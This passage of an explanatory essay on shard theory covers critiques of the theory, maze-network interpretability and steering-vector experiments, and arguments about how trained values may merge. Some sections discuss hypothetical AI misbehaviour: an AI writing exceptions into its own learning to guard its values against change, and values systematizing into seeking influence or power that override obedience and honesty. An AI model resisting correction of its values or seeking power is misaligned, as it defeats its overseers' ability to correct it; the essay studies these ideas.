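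The sixth and seventh theses are the easiest to test. A learner's early experiences can affect what it learns later. Suppose a simple learner estimates the value of every restaurant at 0 and always goes to the one with the highest estimate. If its first meal is worth 1, it will keep returning to that restaurant and never discover the one next door, where a meal is worth 5. LawrenceC accepted that effects like this exist. Shard theorists expect them to be large in almost all current reinforcement-learning methods, and the seventh thesis is that they are also orderly enough for trainers to exploit.

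LawrenceC doubted this because of experiments on small networks that add numbers as if on a clock face, where nine plus five makes two. Such networks often represent numbers as waves. One small transformer, the design behind language models, used between three and five frequencies, while a simpler type of network used up to 50. Even transformers trained on the same data settled on different frequencies when their random starting parameters differed. But all these networks learn to add, so the results show that chance affects how they compute, not that it affects anything like a preference. LawrenceC also cited a study in which copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, generalised differently, which is closer to what the seventh thesis denies. If chance matters as much for values, a record of rewards might at best predict a range of possible agents.

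He doubted the fourth thesis because, like Christiano, he thought that training selects for agents that pursue reward, and that this selection gets stronger as training covers more kinds of tasks. Turner replied with a story about a gunsmith who knows little biology and concludes that evolution will produce wolves with sniper rifles because they would be far fitter than other wolves. The gunsmith is wrong because evolution can produce an advantage only if small changes can lead to it. Turner's reply is right about selection arguments in general, but small changes may lead Finnveden's AI, which learns from human ratings, to pursue ratings much more easily than they could lead wolves to have rifles.

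*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* lists ten claims. Lang, who was sympathetic to the theory, wrote the list without reading LawrenceC's. Six of the claims don't mention shards. He fully agreed with two of those six, that training dynamics determine how an agent behaves and that alignment researchers should study how people acquire values. He was less convinced by the four that do mention shards, tentatively accepting the definition of a shard and remaining neutral on the three claims about what shards do.

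Comments on the list also revealed misunderstandings. One entry was that reinforcement learning produces "actors, not graders", meaning agents that act on habit instead of searching for whatever scores best on an internal test. A commenter pointed out that AlphaZero does contain a learned grader, which it uses to choose moves. The commenter preferred to say that an agent will mostly think about things other than the grader, such as putting pressure on the opponent's queen. Another commenter persuaded Lang that he had misread Turner's version of the claim.

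Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), in *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, divided the programme into four stages. It starts with a hunch that brains hold clues to alignment. The hunch leads to a two-part question: how do brains keep people aligned with their values, and how can the answer be used in AI? A theory of human values would answer the first part, and insights from it would help with the second. Anthis thought Pope and Turner had so far built a language for stating such a theory. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams are a language in this sense. A researcher can state a claim clearly by drawing an arrow from smoking to cancer, but the rules for drawing the diagrams don't determine whether the claim is true.

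One commenter objected to the question itself, arguing that a person's values often contradict one another and that their apparent unity is a rationalisation. Turner suggested asking how genes, in a modern Western culture, reliably produce influences that make people help their families and friends. That question must have an answer whether or not a person's values are unified. Turner also told Anthis that calling the present version a theory "may have been a mistake".

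### A formula that fits every agent

Lang had already given a formula for shards when he questioned the diamond plan. It multiplies each shard's bids by its activation, adds up the results for each action, and applies the softmax function to the totals. Suppose an agent in a maze can head for some cheese or for the top right corner. A cheese shard bids (2, 0) and a corner shard bids (0, 2), where the first number is the bid for the cheese and the second is for the corner. With an activation of 0.5, the corner shard contributes (0, 1).

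If the cheese is close and its shard has an activation of 0.9, that shard contributes (1.8, 0). The totals are then 1.8 for the cheese and 1 for the corner, so the agent goes for the cheese with probability e^1.8/(e^1.8 + e^1), or 69 per cent. If the cheese is further away and the activation falls to 0.2, the totals are 0.4 and 1, and the probability is 35 per cent. The agent now prefers the corner, although neither shard's bids have changed.

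The same formula can describe any agent that gives every action a nonzero probability. The agent needs only one shard, always fully active, whose bid for each action is the logarithm of that action's probability. If an agent goes for the cheese 69 per cent of the time and the corner 31 per cent, its shard bids log 0.69, or −0.37, for the cheese and log 0.31, or −1.17, for the corner. The softmax function exponentiates the bids, giving 0.69 and 0.31, and leaves these values unchanged because they already add up to 1. This also works for a near-perfect maximiser of reward, the kind of agent that shard theorists say training will not usually produce.

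So the formula rules out nothing unless there are limits on what counts as a shard. Requiring every shard to be inactive most of the time would exclude the all-purpose shard, but a critic could then invent a separate shard for each observation, so the number of shards needs a limit too. Even a few rarely active shards can imitate any policy if their bids vary freely between observations, so the bids must also follow some simple rule, such as "move towards the cheese". Another possible limit is to allow only shards that the agent's past rewards could have formed.

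With such limits, the formula makes definite predictions. If an experimenter removes the cheese, the agent in the example should head for the corner 73 per cent of the time. If the experimenter could remove the pull of the corner and leave the cheese close by, the agent should go for the cheese 86 per cent of the time. These two figures imply that the agent should go for the cheese 69 per cent of the time when both influences are present. If it did so 95 per cent of the time, the two shards would not be contributing independently. A theorist could save the formula by adding a third shard that activates only when the other two do, unless that would exceed the limit on the number of shards.

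Even a perfect fit would not show how many shards the agent has. Two shards that each bid (1, 0) with the same activation produce the same choices as one that bids (2, 0). Researchers need to examine the training record or the network's internals to choose between these descriptions.

### Informal and right, or formal and wrong?

The dispute over vagueness was sharpest in the comments on a forum post about power. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) built on Turner's earlier result that seeking power is useful under most reward functions. They assumed that training gives an agent a random goal from those consistent with the rewards it received, and argued that such an agent would tend to seek power in new situations. Turner, who by then regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the earlier work, objected that trained networks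 do not acquire goals in this way.

Victoria Krakovna replied that she knew what kind of object a utility function was but not what a shard was. She said it might be a policy, a utility function that applies only in one context, or something else. She found shard theory promising but did not expect to understand it well until a paper made its claims precise. Turner wrote that "it's better to be informal and right than to be formal and wrong". Krakovna objected that informality makes it hard to tell whether someone is right. Without definitions, she couldn't tell whether Turner's claims contradicted hers. She also thought it a bad sign that someone outside the team had written the clearest summary.

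Turner argued in his defence that others can check a prediction even if the reasoning behind it is a set of intuitions. Before he saw how a maze-solving network behaved in new mazes, he predicted that it would tend to go to the region where the cheese had always been during training, and would search for cheese more strongly once there. This outcome would be very unlikely if the network had learned a random goal consistent with its training rewards. Those rewards did not determine the value of squares where the agent had never found cheese, so most such goals would send it somewhere irrelevant.

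Krakovna said that she and Janos Kramar had claimed to predict only a tendency to seek power, not where an agent would go. An agent with Turner's "motivations" might well seek power too. Turner conceded that their conclusion followed from their assumption but still rejected the assumption.

Another participant pointed out that a utility function can describe an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't contain one, just as momentum is conserved even if an object is labelled with the wrong momentum. Turner agreed that anyone can find a reward function to fit behaviour they have already observed, and said this was why he cared about predictions made in advance. The older picture of the agent as a maximiser therefore has the same weakness as Lang's formula, so critics can't reject shard theory for flexibility alone.

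If other people cannot derive Turner's successful predictions from the published essays, those predictions may come from his intuition about neural networks rather than from shard theory. Researchers could test this by giving several people the essays and an agent's training record, then comparing their forecasts with those of equally experienced people who had not read the essays. If the readers agreed with each other and forecast more accurately, that would show that the theory itself helps.

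Lang found that the definition of a shard predicted little for agents trained by policy gradients, beyond rewarded actions becoming more likely, which he thought was close to a tautology. He preferred to call shard theory a frame or paradigm, and believed it could still improve people's forecasts. At least one person he knew had much better views on alignment after reading Turner's essay on reward.

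Turner gave Anthis a more specific prediction about an agent trained on mazes where it starts on the left and the exit is red and somewhere in the right half. In new mazes, Turner expects the agent to go towards red squares when it can see any and to go right when it cannot, and to do both competently. An agent that searched for one fixed target in every maze would be evidence against this prediction. This is a much better test than the sunflower example, which excluded only a claim that nobody believes. The sixth thesis, that a network's design matters little, could also be tested by training a large transformer and a large network of the kind used for images on the same data in the same order. Clearly different preferences would refute it.

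The term "shard" is vague, as critics charge, but it is too strong to call the whole programme unfalsifiable. The worry is that if a prediction failed, theorists could give up the sixth and seventh theses and still describe every agent as a collection of shards.

### Reception

The essays quickly found readers in a small community. Soares, who had argued against the diamond plan, gave LawrenceC a $3,000 prize for his summary. Lang wrote his own during MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. LawrenceC had asked the shard theorists for a formal model, closer ties to psychology and genetics, and experiments on small networks like those of Langosco and colleagues. Bose later compared the theory with psychological research, and Turner took up the experiments.

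A review of the central essay credited it with spreading good ideas under memorable names and with leading some people at AI companies to think about the mathematical structure of human values. But the reviewer thought almost none of its true claims were original, since most had appeared in work on the predictive brain or on minds made of many agents. The new claims, such as the inaccessible genome, seemed confused to the reviewer. The reviewer also complained that the new vocabulary made older research harder to find, and that the forum gave people more credit for renaming an idea than for pointing to earlier work. The criticism about originality is fair for the idea of competing parts, but less fair for the attempt to derive those parts from a history of rewards, which most of the earlier work did not make.

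Ngo thought the theory mostly restated what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is just a set of heuristics. He also complained that its advocates were so keen to refute the rational maximiser that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner replied that "heuristics" usually suggests many shallow statistical rules, whereas he meant interlocking rules from which intelligence gradually develops. He said he had also written about how rational agents emerge, though only once in detail.

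Turner then explained why he had written so little more. He had burned out before getting beyond introductory material. People who did not seem to understand the idea told him that everyone already knew it, or that they had invented it themselves, and he felt he was failing to communicate his intuitions. Theory also seemed less urgent until he had confirmed that real networks develop several situational shards, and he decided "to just get results empirically". During LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, he learned that more people had valued the essays than he had realised. Another user offered to interview him and write the missing introduction.

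People discussing shard theory later have kept parts of it but disagreed about what it contributed. In 2025, one commenter on Azarbal and Gillioz's experiment thought the theory's good parts amounted to explaining policy gradients to safety researchers, who had needed the explanation. Another doubted that the researchers had needed it, but thought they had neglected the possibility of shaping an AI's desires by choosing rewards carefully.

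In March 2026, a forum user asked in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* whether to re-examine the nine theses, now that language models write out much of their reasoning before they answer. One commenter called the theory "dangerously incomplete". The commenter accepted that current language models are not maximisers and do not aim at reward, but expected both to change as models became more intelligent and reflective. The same commenter thought that the theory described animals better than adult people, and that its use so far had probably caused more mistakes than progress. Nobody went through the theses one by one. One participant suggested studying models' written reasoning further and connecting shards with the personas that language models adopt.

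## 2023 to 2024: experiments on a maze-solving network

In January 2023 Turner began testing the theory on a real network with Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, whom he was mentoring at MATS. They picked one of the maze solvers that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It sometimes misgeneralised, and it was too large for anyone to understand by reading its parameters. They posted their first results on LessWrong in March as *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In October Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) expanded the post into a paper with the same title and more careful statistics.

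### A mouse trained to find cheese in one corner

The network controls a mouse in a randomly generated maze. At each step it receives a 64×64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of the picture. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 corner, on a random free square, and the mouse learned to reach it nearly every time.

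When the team put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In one maze it came within three squares of the cheese and still left for the corner.

Unlike in CoinRun, where running to the end of the level earned the full reward, the mouse must still find the right square among as many as 25 after it reaches the corner region. One commenter concluded that "go to the corner" can't be the network's goal, since it doesn't maximise reward in training, and that the network must have learned several goals. But "go to the corner, then look for cheese" earns the full reward, and one could call that a single two-step routine.

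Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks, the first with cheese always in the top-right square, the second with cheese somewhere in the top-right 2×2 squares, and so on up to 15×15. The first two never pursued cheese outside the corner, while the others sometimes did. Even the 15×15 network occasionally ignored the cheese and went to the top right. The places where the mouse had earned rewards therefore affected where it would look for cheese, as shard theorists expect, but people who think that networks generalise better from more varied training would expect this too.

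### What the team expected

Shortly before the March post, Turner published a questionnaire, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, under his username TurnTrout. In it he described the training and asked readers to forecast what the team had found. Team members had recorded their own forecasts privately and planned to release them later. Their expectations are known from what they wrote after seeing the results, which is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand.

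| What the team says it expected | What it found |
|---|---|
| The mouse will be less drawn to cheese that looks far away, even if the walk is no longer | True of this network, but the effect is small and uneven across the others |
| The network has a goal of reaching cheese and a goal of reaching the corner | Incomplete, because in some mazes the mouse went to neither |
| If the mouse must choose between cheese and corner at a point close to the corner, it is more likely to choose cheese | The first analysis showed the opposite, and a later one treated that as a statistical artefact |

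Because of the second expectation, the team dismissed mazes where the mouse went to neither place as exceptions, and they corrected this mistake only late in the project.

Turner's forecast that the mouse would search harder for cheese near the top-right corner held up well. The cheese's distance from that corner mattered more than anything else the team measured. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour to reach cheese near the corner, but in another, where the cheese was further from the corner, it would not make a two-square detour.

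Several outsiders answered the questionnaire, and their forecasts are useful because most did not rely on shard theory. Those who gave a clear figure put the chance that the team would find one sub-policy for cheese and another for the corner at between 60 and 85 per cent. One reader, who had talked to the team and may have picked up hints, guessed that the network would generally go right but turn towards cheese within about five squares. The same reader expected straight-line distance to matter more than walking distance, only because they thought this was the simplest thing for such a network to learn. Another reader gave an 80 per cent chance that the network plans towards a single objective, so the result was not obvious to everyone.

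### Why the mouse chooses the cheese

To find out what the choice depends on, Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the corner region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork, because the mouse faces no choice in the other mazes. They then tested eleven measures of the maze, mostly distances between the fork, the cheese and the corner. Six predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese", which is right 71.4 per cent of the time.

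The main analysis used three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight line from the fork to the cheese. A logistic regression multiplied each distance by a weight, added up the results and turned the total into a probability with the sigmoid function. It predicted correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes not used to fit it, which reduced the error rate from 28.6 per cent to 17.6. Each distance had a negative weight, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger.

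The paper concludes that the network pursues context-dependent goals. Predictable choices alone don't establish this, because an agent with fixed values can also switch between targets. Suppose an agent values cheese at 10 and the corner at 8, and each step of distance multiplies these values by 0.9. A corner ten steps away is then worth 2.8. If the cheese is five steps away, it is worth 5.9 and the agent goes to it. If the cheese is fifteen steps away, it is worth 2.1 and the agent goes to the corner.

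That is why the straight-line distance from the fork matters so much to the argument. An agent of this kind should care only about the number of steps, so it should want two pieces of cheese equally if each is ten steps away, even if one is just behind a wall and the other is at the end of a long corridor. Shard theorists expect the mouse to be drawn more strongly to the cheese behind the wall, because cheese that looks close on the screen resembles the situations in which the mouse was rewarded. Before the project started, Turner had proposed a behavioural experiment to look for this effect after controlling for the number of steps.

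Straight-line distance has a weak effect. Dropping it from the regression lowers accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, about seven mazes in a validation set of roughly 1,050. Dropping the number of steps instead lowers accuracy by only 0.5 points, because the two distances have a correlation of 0.89 and each can largely stand in for the other. Among the thirteen networks for which the paper repeats the analysis, the weight on straight-line distance is zero in three and positive in one, while the number of steps and the distance to the corner have negative weights in all thirteen. For the main network, Mini and colleagues write that the sign of the straight-line effect never flipped, yet the paper lists a positive weight for the regression that includes all six useful distances. They say they are more cautious about straight-line distance than about the number of steps.

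Even if the effect were solid, it could have another explanation. Convolutional layers pass information only a short way across the picture at a time, so a network that computes walking distance might do so less accurately when the cheese is far away on the screen. Its choices could then depend on straight-line distance even if it had no separate value that activates when cheese looks near.

The detours for cheese near the corner are harder to fit to a fixed scale. A defender of the older picture would have to say that the mouse values cheese more the further it lies to the top right. Team members conceded that a clever utility function like this might work, but they thought it would look contrived. A shard theorist can instead derive the pattern from where the mouse had found cheese before.

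### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team next looked for activations that tracked the cheese's position. Each convolutional layer produces channels, which are grids of numbers that show how strongly the layer responds to some pattern in each part of the picture. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive numbers moved with it, and the same happened in ten other channels.

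A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting what the mouse does. To test whether these eleven channels affect its behaviour, the team ran the network on one maze but swapped in the channels' activations from another. If the channels affect behaviour only by encoding where the cheese is, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if the walls are very different. Activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if the cheese had moved.

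Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the fork in 40 per cent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed it in 11 per cent. The difference is large, but the second figure would be close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they must carry something else as well.

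A second measure gives a less impressive picture. It averages the change in action probabilities over every square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels respond to a change in the cheese's position. But even when the cheese hasn't moved, replacing them disturbs behaviour more than replacing the others. In the March post, Turner called these results a bit weaker than he expected. The team thought it had probably picked channels with an unusually large effect on behaviour, and that an average over all squares hides a few large changes at the places where the mouse has to choose.

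In the best-known experiment, the team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid point corresponding to a chosen place in the maze, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often went to that place and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the route from the start to the top-right corner, and less well the further they were from that route. For the most distant corners, a team member guessed that editing about eleven activations would succeed half the time for the top left and 14 per cent of the time for the bottom right.

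The paper measures success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead straight to the target:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps and each p is the probability the network gives the correct move at that step. In mazes of 13×13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. The root adjusts for the route's length, so these scores are higher than the probability of completing the whole route without a wrong turn. On a ten-step route, a score of 0.647 means that the mouse walks straight to the target 1.3 per cent of the time (0.647¹⁰), and 0.695 means 2.6 per cent. It might still get there after a few wrong turns. The team removed the cheese for these measurements, so the edit did not have to counteract the cheese's influence on the mouse.

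Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have ways of finding cheese that the team had not identified.

### Has anyone found the wanting?

One reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cross on a treasure map changes where someone using the map will dig, but the cross is not their desire for treasure.

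A team member replied that motivation must eventually reduce to ordinary computations, so a channel that pulls the mouse towards whatever place it marks is part of the mouse's motivation. Grietzer answered that different channels seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, whereas editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in some parts of the maze, possibly including the top right. If so, each channel feeds a slightly different cheese-seeking computation, and together these would make up a shard.

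The reply is reasonable as a description, but later layers of the network turn "cheese here" into "go there", and the team wrote that it did not yet understand how those layers use the channels. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), by a participant in the ARENA training programme, examines some of them. Many channels in the last convolutional layer have a simple interpretation, such as "go up" or "go right". These directions lead to the cheese when it is in the top-right corner, but they often lead to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. By this layer, the network seems to represent directions rather than targets, so any competition between cheese and corner has probably happened earlier.

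### Subtracting the cheese

The team also changed behaviour with steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a network's activations to alter what it does without retraining it. To make the "cheese vector", they recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start in both, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step as the mouse moved through the maze.

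At the starting square, this restores the activations for a maze without cheese. Once the mouse moves, the terms no longer cancel, so it was not obvious that the method would work. Across 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the method was not just damaging the network.

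Adding the cheese vector, however, did nothing. If the vector represented the strength of the mouse's desire for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at one place in the maze. On this account, subtracting the vector hides the cheese, while adding it supplies information the network already has. A vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position, as this explanation predicts. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector doesn't make the mouse behave as it does when the cheese is removed, so hiding the cheese can't be the whole effect.

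The team made the "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version in which they had opened a path to the extreme top-right square. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make this less likely. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, and the team was surprised that the two did not interfere with each other.

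This is some evidence that the network handles the cheese and the corner separately. It doesn't show that their strengths add up as in Lang's softmax formula. Testing that would mean switching off each influence in turn. Subtracting the cheese vector more or less switches off the cheese's influence, but the team had no equivalent for the corner.

In January 2023, after the cheese vector had worked in a few mazes, Turner estimated a 60 per cent chance that the technique would also change the values of language models. Researchers have since used it to steer language models.

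### How far away does the cheese matter?

In September 2024, a forum user who had taken a course in AI alignment used the same network to test the claim that shards activate in particular contexts. The user hypothesized that the cheese affects the mouse only when it is nearby. The experiments used mazes of 15×15 squares without inner walls, so that only distance separated the mouse from the cheese.

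Without cheese, the mouse preferred the top right only when it was near an edge or another corner, and it showed no clear direction in the middle of the maze. Adding cheese changed its behaviour sharply near the cheese and hardly at all further off. The cheese's influence on the network's later layers faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally (eight steps), and its effect on behaviour covered roughly the same area.

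The author then trained probes on the activations of different layers to detect whether the maze contained cheese. Early layers process the whole image, so the probes should do well there. The author expected later layers to drop the information when the mouse was too far away for the cheese to matter, with accuracy falling suddenly at the layer that determines whether the mouse pursues the cheese.

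In most layers, the probes could tell almost perfectly whether there was cheese, wherever the mouse was. Accuracy fell to about 90 per cent only at the final layer, which scores the possible moves. By the layer that contains the eleven cheese channels, a probe needed only one activation to detect cheese, compared with more than a hundred in the first layer probed. Activations in the cheese-channel layer could also be used to estimate the distance between mouse and cheese very accurately.

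This result counts against the simple view that a shard is a circuit that turns off outside its context. The network still detects distant cheese but doesn't act on it. A shard theorist can say that detecting the cheese is part of the mouse's world model, and that the shard is whatever turns detection into movement and switches off with distance. The changes in the later layers fit that reading, because they grow as the mouse approaches and peak in the layer just before the final one. But a probe can find information that a network never uses, and the author made no edits to test whether these layers cause the behaviour. The author also acknowledged that mazes without walls are very unlike the ones in training, so the mouse's aimlessness in the middle may reveal little about what it does in a corridor.

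### Other agents in games

Some years earlier, Jacob Hilton and colleagues had made an agent in the game CoinRun blind to particular objects with small changes to its network. They found those changes by running an optimisation, whereas Turner's team found theirs by hand. Neither Hilton's result nor the discovery that a maze network keeps track of cheese depends on shard theory.

A gridworld with moving obstacles produced a better example of reward strengthening the wrong thing. The program represented each object as a number, and the numbers for obstacles and the goal happened to be close. Agents that learned to avoid obstacles therefore also tended to avoid the goal, much as the baby's reward for grabbing juice also strengthened its response to the adult. When a researcher removed single components from a small transformer trained on this task, the removals had surprisingly clear effects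 on particular behaviours. The researcher saw no strong reason for such neat divisions to appear in larger models and did not expect them to.

Readers of the maze results also argued over whether a better learning algorithm would produce the same behavior. One expected that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model, would go to the cheese in new mazes more often than this network, which did so 69 per cent of the time in the team's first analysis, and offered a small bounty for running the experiment. A second prediction was that a slight change to the training, such as scattering the cheese over 25 random squares of the whole maze, would produce a mouse that nearly always finds it. Turner disagreed about most small changes but thought scattering the cheese might well work. Both sides thus agreed that the network's behavior depends on where the cheese was during training.

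### Shards or heuristics?

The experiments are good evidence for the modest claim that training with a single reward can leave a network drawn to more than one thing. The network was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, but it was drawn to both the cheese and the top right of the maze, and people could partly predict from the maze which pull would win. Turner's team also found a part of the network that mostly drives one of the two pulls. These results make it less likely that training always produces an agent with a single, consistently pursued goal.

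It is much less clear that shard theory deserves the credit, because the results fit about as well with the simpler view Ngo mentioned, that a network is just a set of heuristics. A mouse that follows the rules "go up and right" and "if cheese is near, go to it" would behave much as this one does, and the reader who forecast those rules did so by asking what would be easiest for the network to learn. Another commenter on the questionnaire wanted the team to record what it would expect both if its assumptions were right and if they were wrong. Without that, a correct forecast can't favor shard theory over a rival theory that makes the same forecast.

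The maze experiments don't test Turner's reply to Ngo that shards interlock in a way that shallow heuristics don't. The mouse doesn't need foresight about its own training, and the network's design gives it little ability to search through plans. The mouse also has only one source of reward, so the experiments can't show whether two different rewards would have produced two different shards.

The forum user who wrote about ketamine and maths proposed an experiment that might distinguish between the two ideas. An agent first earns reward for jumping high, then learns that some items raise its jumping ability and others lower it. It then encounters green potions, which reduce how high it can jump but multiply its reward, so that drinking them increases its reward overall. A collection of reflexes should come to favour the potions, because drinking them is followed by more reward. An agent that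 has a strong shard for jumping high and can predict what the potions do should try one and then avoid them.

The proposer held this only as a weak hypothesis, because the habit of drinking might grow faster than the agent's understanding of what the potions do. The agent would also need to predict the results of its actions, which the maze network was never trained to do. But the two accounts lead to different predictions, and anyone could write both down before training starts.

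## Do many values merge into one goal as agents grow capable?

The maze-solving network could not detect that the cheese and the corner pulled it in different directions, so it could not act on the conflict. A more capable agent might do both. Consolidation is the process by which many contextual values merge, or reorganise, into fewer and more general ones. If consolidation goes far enough, shard theory describes only the early stage of an agent that later pursues one goal at the expense of everything else.

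"One goal" can mean a coherent set of preferences or a single thing the agent cares about. A coherent agent chooses as if it were maximising one fixed scale of preference, but that scale can cover many things, just as a shopper with settled tastes and a fixed budget spends coherently on bread, books and train tickets. A single-minded agent cares about only one thing, such as diamonds. Most arguments that values merge support coherence much better than single-mindedness.

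### Guarding the present mixture

In September 2022 Turner defined value drift as a substantial change, caused by reinforcement events, in the balance of power among the shards that are active in everyday situations. His main example is Alice, an atheist who is dating a religious man, Rick. Rewards build shards in her for making Rick happy and being liked by him. Converting would serve both, but her other shards would bid against an open plan to convert. The Rick shards therefore favor more acceptable reasons for going to church, such as showing respect or spending time together. She goes, the visits bring reward, and a religious shard grows until she converts.

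One reader objected that all of Alice's shards use the same world model, so if the Rick shards can use it to predict her conversion, the atheist shard can too. Turner replied that some planning may be unconscious and that some shards may not have access to the model's predictions, though he called this an important uncertainty. Another reader explained Alice's churchgoing without any scheming by the shards. Alice has many half-formed thoughts about church, and those that no shard strongly opposes, such as sitting close to Rick, survive and add up to a habit of going. This explanation assumes less about what shards can do.

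Turner also considered how an agent could keep its values when someone else controls its rewards. In his example, a kidnapper plans to turn you into an addict by stimulating your brain's reward circuits. Credit assignment depends only on what is happening in your brain, so if you could imagine vividly enough that you were rescuing a puppy, the reward would strengthen your altruism. Turner doubted that people could fool themselves this thoroughly, but thought an AI might write exceptions into its own learning process.

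A commenter pointed out that an agent has to detach its thoughts from reality to do this, which is practical only if the threats are rare and predictable. The trick also doesn't help an AI that builds a successor with different values. *Value drift threat models* argues that the first AI to have thoughts that endanger its values probably won't recognise the danger unless someone has trained it to.

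An agent that learned to protect its values from change would preserve whatever mixture of values it had at that point. This could make it more coherent, because the weights of its values would stop shifting, but it would not reduce their number. The agent would not have to resist every change, either. Turner gave anger management as an example of drift that a person can welcome, and suggested that an AI with some concern for people might seek out situations that reward it for helping them.

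### Values that become special cases

In *Value systematization* (October 2023), Richard Ngo described a process that could remove values. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent them as special cases of simpler, broader values. Ngo compares this with science, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. In his clearest human example, utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. In less drastic cases, someone who objects to several ways people harm nature may become an environmentalist, and a child who wants to win games may grow into an adult who wants large achievements.

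How far an agent systematizes its values depends on two pressures. Simplicity favours the broader value, while what Ngo calls conservatism favours keeping existing values and goals. People balance the two differently, and the balance also depends on the subject. We argue about consistent moral principles but rarely feel a need to systematize our taste in food. Ngo therefore warns against assuming that AIs will systematize as much as moral philosophers do.

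He gives several examples of what an AI's early values might turn into:

| Values learned early in training | What they might become |
|---|---|
| Forming emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
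| Obedience, human morality | Doing what the human would ideally have wanted |

The last two might be good outcomes. In the first two, the original values could have coexisted with obedience and honesty, but the broad value gives the AI a reason to override both.

Training might favour such a merger. Suppose a network has learned to value juice, cake and berries at 1 each, and regularisation penalises the sum of its squared weights, which is 3. If the network already has a concept of sweet things, it can put a weight of 1 on that concept alone and value each food as before, with a penalty of only 1. The penalty is lowest, at 0.75, with a weight of 0.75 on sweetness and 0.25 on each food. With twenty foods, the weights would be about 0.95 on sweetness and 0.05 on each food. The broad value takes a larger share as it covers more cases, although some of each specific value remains. In the three-food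 case, the network would also value a sweet poison at 0.75, even though it was never rewarded for touching one.

This depends on the world model already containing the concept, which Ngo also thinks matters. He would prefer to measure simplicity in circuits rather than weights, but doesn't know how. He mentions a possible parallel in grokking, where a network that has already fitted its training data suddenly begins to generalise much better after much more training, apparently because it has found a simpler solution.

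Values can also narrow, which Ngo calls value concretization. For example, an AI that wants resources might end up wanting only money if it trains for a long time in settings where money is the only resource. Concretization can work together with systematization. Once most of an agent's values have merged, any value left over adds disproportionate complexity, and training may discard it.

Ngo is broadly sympathetic to shard theory, but thinks it does not account for how drastically values could change. Someone who cares about honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever lying helps. In shard terms, the honesty shard has lost almost all its power in a negotiation. Ngo is therefore sceptical of using shards to argue that the risk from AI is low. He also concedes that the idea is very speculative.

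### Why would anyone trade X for W?

A commenter on Ngo's essay asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W, just because W is a simple summary of the three. It could use W as a quick guide when planning and check the results against X, Y and Z. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the economy, but care about it only because a better economy helps them both. The commenter thought people drift towards abstractions because their values keep changing, so a value that begins as a means can become an end.

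Ngo answered that the narrow values often don't fully make sense on their own. A person with two conflicting moral rules has no procedure for choosing between them, and may not be sure what counts as lying. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway tram from five people to one, refuse to push someone in front of it, and also say that using a lever makes no moral difference. Adopting a broader principle settles such cases, but it changes the rules it was meant to summarise. Ngo expects highly capable minds to look for and repair parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

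But a mind can also resolve a conflict by adding an exception. Another commenter pointed out that chess players' rules become finer and more implicit as the players improve. An agent that learned morality this way could become more consistent while its values grew more complicated. It could also follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people often do. This has a drawback, which the next example measures, but having several values doesn't cause it.

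### The juice and the toy

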